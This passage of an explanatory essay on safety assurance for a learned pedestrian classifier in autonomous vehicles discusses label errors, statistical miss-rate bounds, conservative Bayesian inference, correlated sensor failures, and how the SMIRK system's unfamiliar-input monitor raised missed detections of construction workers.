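In fog, though, both teams may overlook the same people. The developers can check for this with staged scenes. Suppose reviewers overlook six of 300 people in scenes staged on foggy nights. If the classifier also misses those six, its true miss rate in such conditions is about two percentage points higher than the measured rate.

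So the developers can correct most of the wrong labels, but they cannot label people from camera pictures that do not show them clearly. They have to limit the claim to people whom reviewers can see in the pictures and rely on other parts of the vehicle to handle the rest.

### A claim the evidence can support

The original argument concluded that the model behaves safely in the listed conditions. After this work, the developers could make a narrower claim. Suppose a separate test set has 1,000 pedestrians in each cell, two teams have checked its labels, and the new classifier misses at most eight pedestrians in any cell.

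Eight misses in 1,000 put the miss rate in one cell below about 1.4%, with 95% confidence. Since there are 18 cells, at least one such bound could easily be wrong. Making all of them hold together with 95% confidence requires a stricter calculation for each cell, which raises the bound to just under 2%. The claim could then read:

> Version 2 of the classifier misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians in each of the 18 cells, with 95% confidence that this holds for all the cells at once.

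It holds under these conditions:

- An earlier stage of the detector has already put a box around the person.
- The person is at least 25 pixels high in the picture and visible to human reviewers.
- The camera, the software and the region are the same as in the test.
- The test pedestrians are a random sample of those in each cell, and none of them appear in the training data.

Three doubts remain. The classifier may use an unlisted cue, it may depend slightly on what surrounds a crossing, and the label reviewers may share some mistakes with one another and with the classifier.

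The claim no longer contains the word "safe". A miss rate of 2% may be acceptable only in a vehicle with several other ways to avoid a collision, so the argument for the whole vehicle has to show that the rate is safe.

### If the system passes, does the cue matter?

An engineer could object that much of this work is unnecessary. If a vehicle passes a large enough test on a true random sample of the situations it will meet, its failure rate is low, whatever cues it uses. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A road test also depends less on labels, because nobody has to annotate a collision.

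For the average failure rate, this is correct. The difficulty is how large the test has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, where a catastrophic failure must be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of an aircraft type. That means a rate of about one in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another m hours without failing is roughly

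n ÷ (n + m).

This formula treats every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. The chance is 50% when m equals n, so even modest confidence in a billion hours of operation requires a billion hours of testing. With 1,000 copies of the system running day and night, the testing would take more than a century.

Regulators do approve airliners, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain that they can do so because they know more than the test results. Careful design and checking have already made them confident that the system has no critical faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the tests. Let p₀ be the prior probability of no critical faults, and let q be the failure rate per hour if there are some. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is

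[p₀ + (1 − p₀)e^(−q(n + m))] ÷ [p₀ + (1 − p₀)e^(−qn)].

Nobody knows q, so in a simple conservative version the engineer uses whichever value gives the lowest answer.

| Prior confidence that there are no critical faults | Chance of no failure in another n hours | Chance of no failure in another 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |
| 50% | at least 82.8% | at least 59.6% |
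| 10% | at least 48.0% | at least 15.7% |

Most of the confidence in the top row comes from the prior. With a prior of 95%, the chance of no failure is at least 95% even without testing. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a new aircraft type needs assurance only for its first few months and first few aircraft, after which experience in service can justify more. On that basis, they suggest 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

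Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to conventional systems and leave machine learning to other work. The reasoning is harder to apply to the pedestrian classifier, which certainly has faults, since it missed some people in the test. The developers could redefine a critical fault as a failure rate above some tolerable level, but they would still need grounds for confidence before the road test. For ordinary software, those grounds include checking the code against a detailed specification, which a learned component lacks. Evidence about cues and labels is one of the few substitutes, so an engineer who relies on conservative Bayesian inference has a reason to want it.

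A random sample also contains few examples of rare conditions. Suppose one in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians happens on the open road at night in fog, and the vehicle misses 30% of those people but nobody else. Its overall miss rate is 0.03%. It has a 41% chance of getting through 3,000 random encounters without a miss, and the resulting bound of 0.1% would be correct. But people walking along unlit roads in fog would face a risk far higher than 0.1%. Showing that the miss rate in this cell is below 2% takes about 149 encounters there without a miss. Random sampling would need roughly 149,000 encounters to collect that many, so testing the cell directly is much more efficient. The developers can then estimate the overall miss rate by weighting each cell's rate by its share of encounters.

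A sample of past operation may not represent future operation. A new camera, a move to a rural area or a change in road markings can break a link between a cue and the correct label, even if that link held throughout the test. Retraining the model creates a new system, to which the old results may not apply. If the developers know which cues the model uses, they can predict which changes matter. Otherwise, they may learn of the problem from accidents.

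The objection does show that a classifier need not use only the features a person would use. A cue that reliably accompanies pedestrians wherever the vehicle operates does no harm, and removing it might reduce accuracy.

### A second sensor

More doubt about a vehicle's camera is acceptable if the vehicle has another way to detect pedestrians. Suppose the camera system misses 2% of pedestrians and the radar misses 5%. If either can trigger the brakes and their misses are independent, the vehicle misses 0.1%. But if the radar misses 40% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the vehicle misses 0.8%, eight times as many.

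Different sensors can miss the same person for several reasons. Fog scatters laser light as well as ordinary light, and a parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car. Developers can also cause shared misses by copying the boxes that annotators drew on the camera pictures onto the laser data, because anyone the annotators overlooked is then unlabelled in both training sets. The drone team's experience with badly calibrated sensors is a reason to measure how often sensors fail together before relying on the calculation that assumes misses are unrelated.

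How the vehicle combines the sensors matters just as much. In SMIRK, the car brakes only if the radar detects an object on a collision course and the camera system then classifies it as a pedestrian. This reduces false alarms, which Borg and colleagues consider very hard for a driver to counteract, but the radar cannot make up for a pedestrian the camera system misses. With the miss rates above, a vehicle that needs both sensors to detect a pedestrian would miss 6.9% of pedestrians if the sensors' misses were unrelated.

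Repeated pictures from one camera are even less independent. If a classifier misses a person in 30% of frames at random, the chance of missing the same person in five frames in a row is 0.24%. But if it misses that person because there are no stripes on the road, it will probably miss them in the next four frames too, since those frames will have no stripes either.

### Monitors that watch for unfamiliar inputs

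SMIRK's monitor is a small network trained to compress and rebuild pictures like those in the training data. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, the monitor treats the object as unfamiliar and prevents braking. On the independent test data, it reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, which brought the system within its limit.

It also rejected real people. Missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927 in 92,592 pictures (0.18% to 3.2%), which was still within the permitted 7%. The developers' own test data had not indicated such a large increase, since misses there rose only from 173 to 193.

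Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were in pictures of adult men, and the only adult man in the independent data was a construction worker. The training data contained people in casual and business clothes. A monitor that learns what is normal from the same pictures as the detector can be affected by the same gaps in the data. Here, the monitor made the system worse at detecting construction workers, who often work beside roads.

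Such a monitor is also poorly suited to catching errors caused by shortcuts. The original data had 200 examples of pedestrians on the open road at night in fog, so a new picture of one would be familiar. The monitor would probably accept it, and the classifier could still give the wrong answer.

A record of disagreements between sensors would be more useful. Whenever the radar tracks something that moves like a person and the classifier labels it "other", the vehicle can save the pictures for reviewers. If many of the pictures show people in similar surroundings, the developers may have found a shortcut that nobody had listed. The record will still omit anyone whom both sensors missed.
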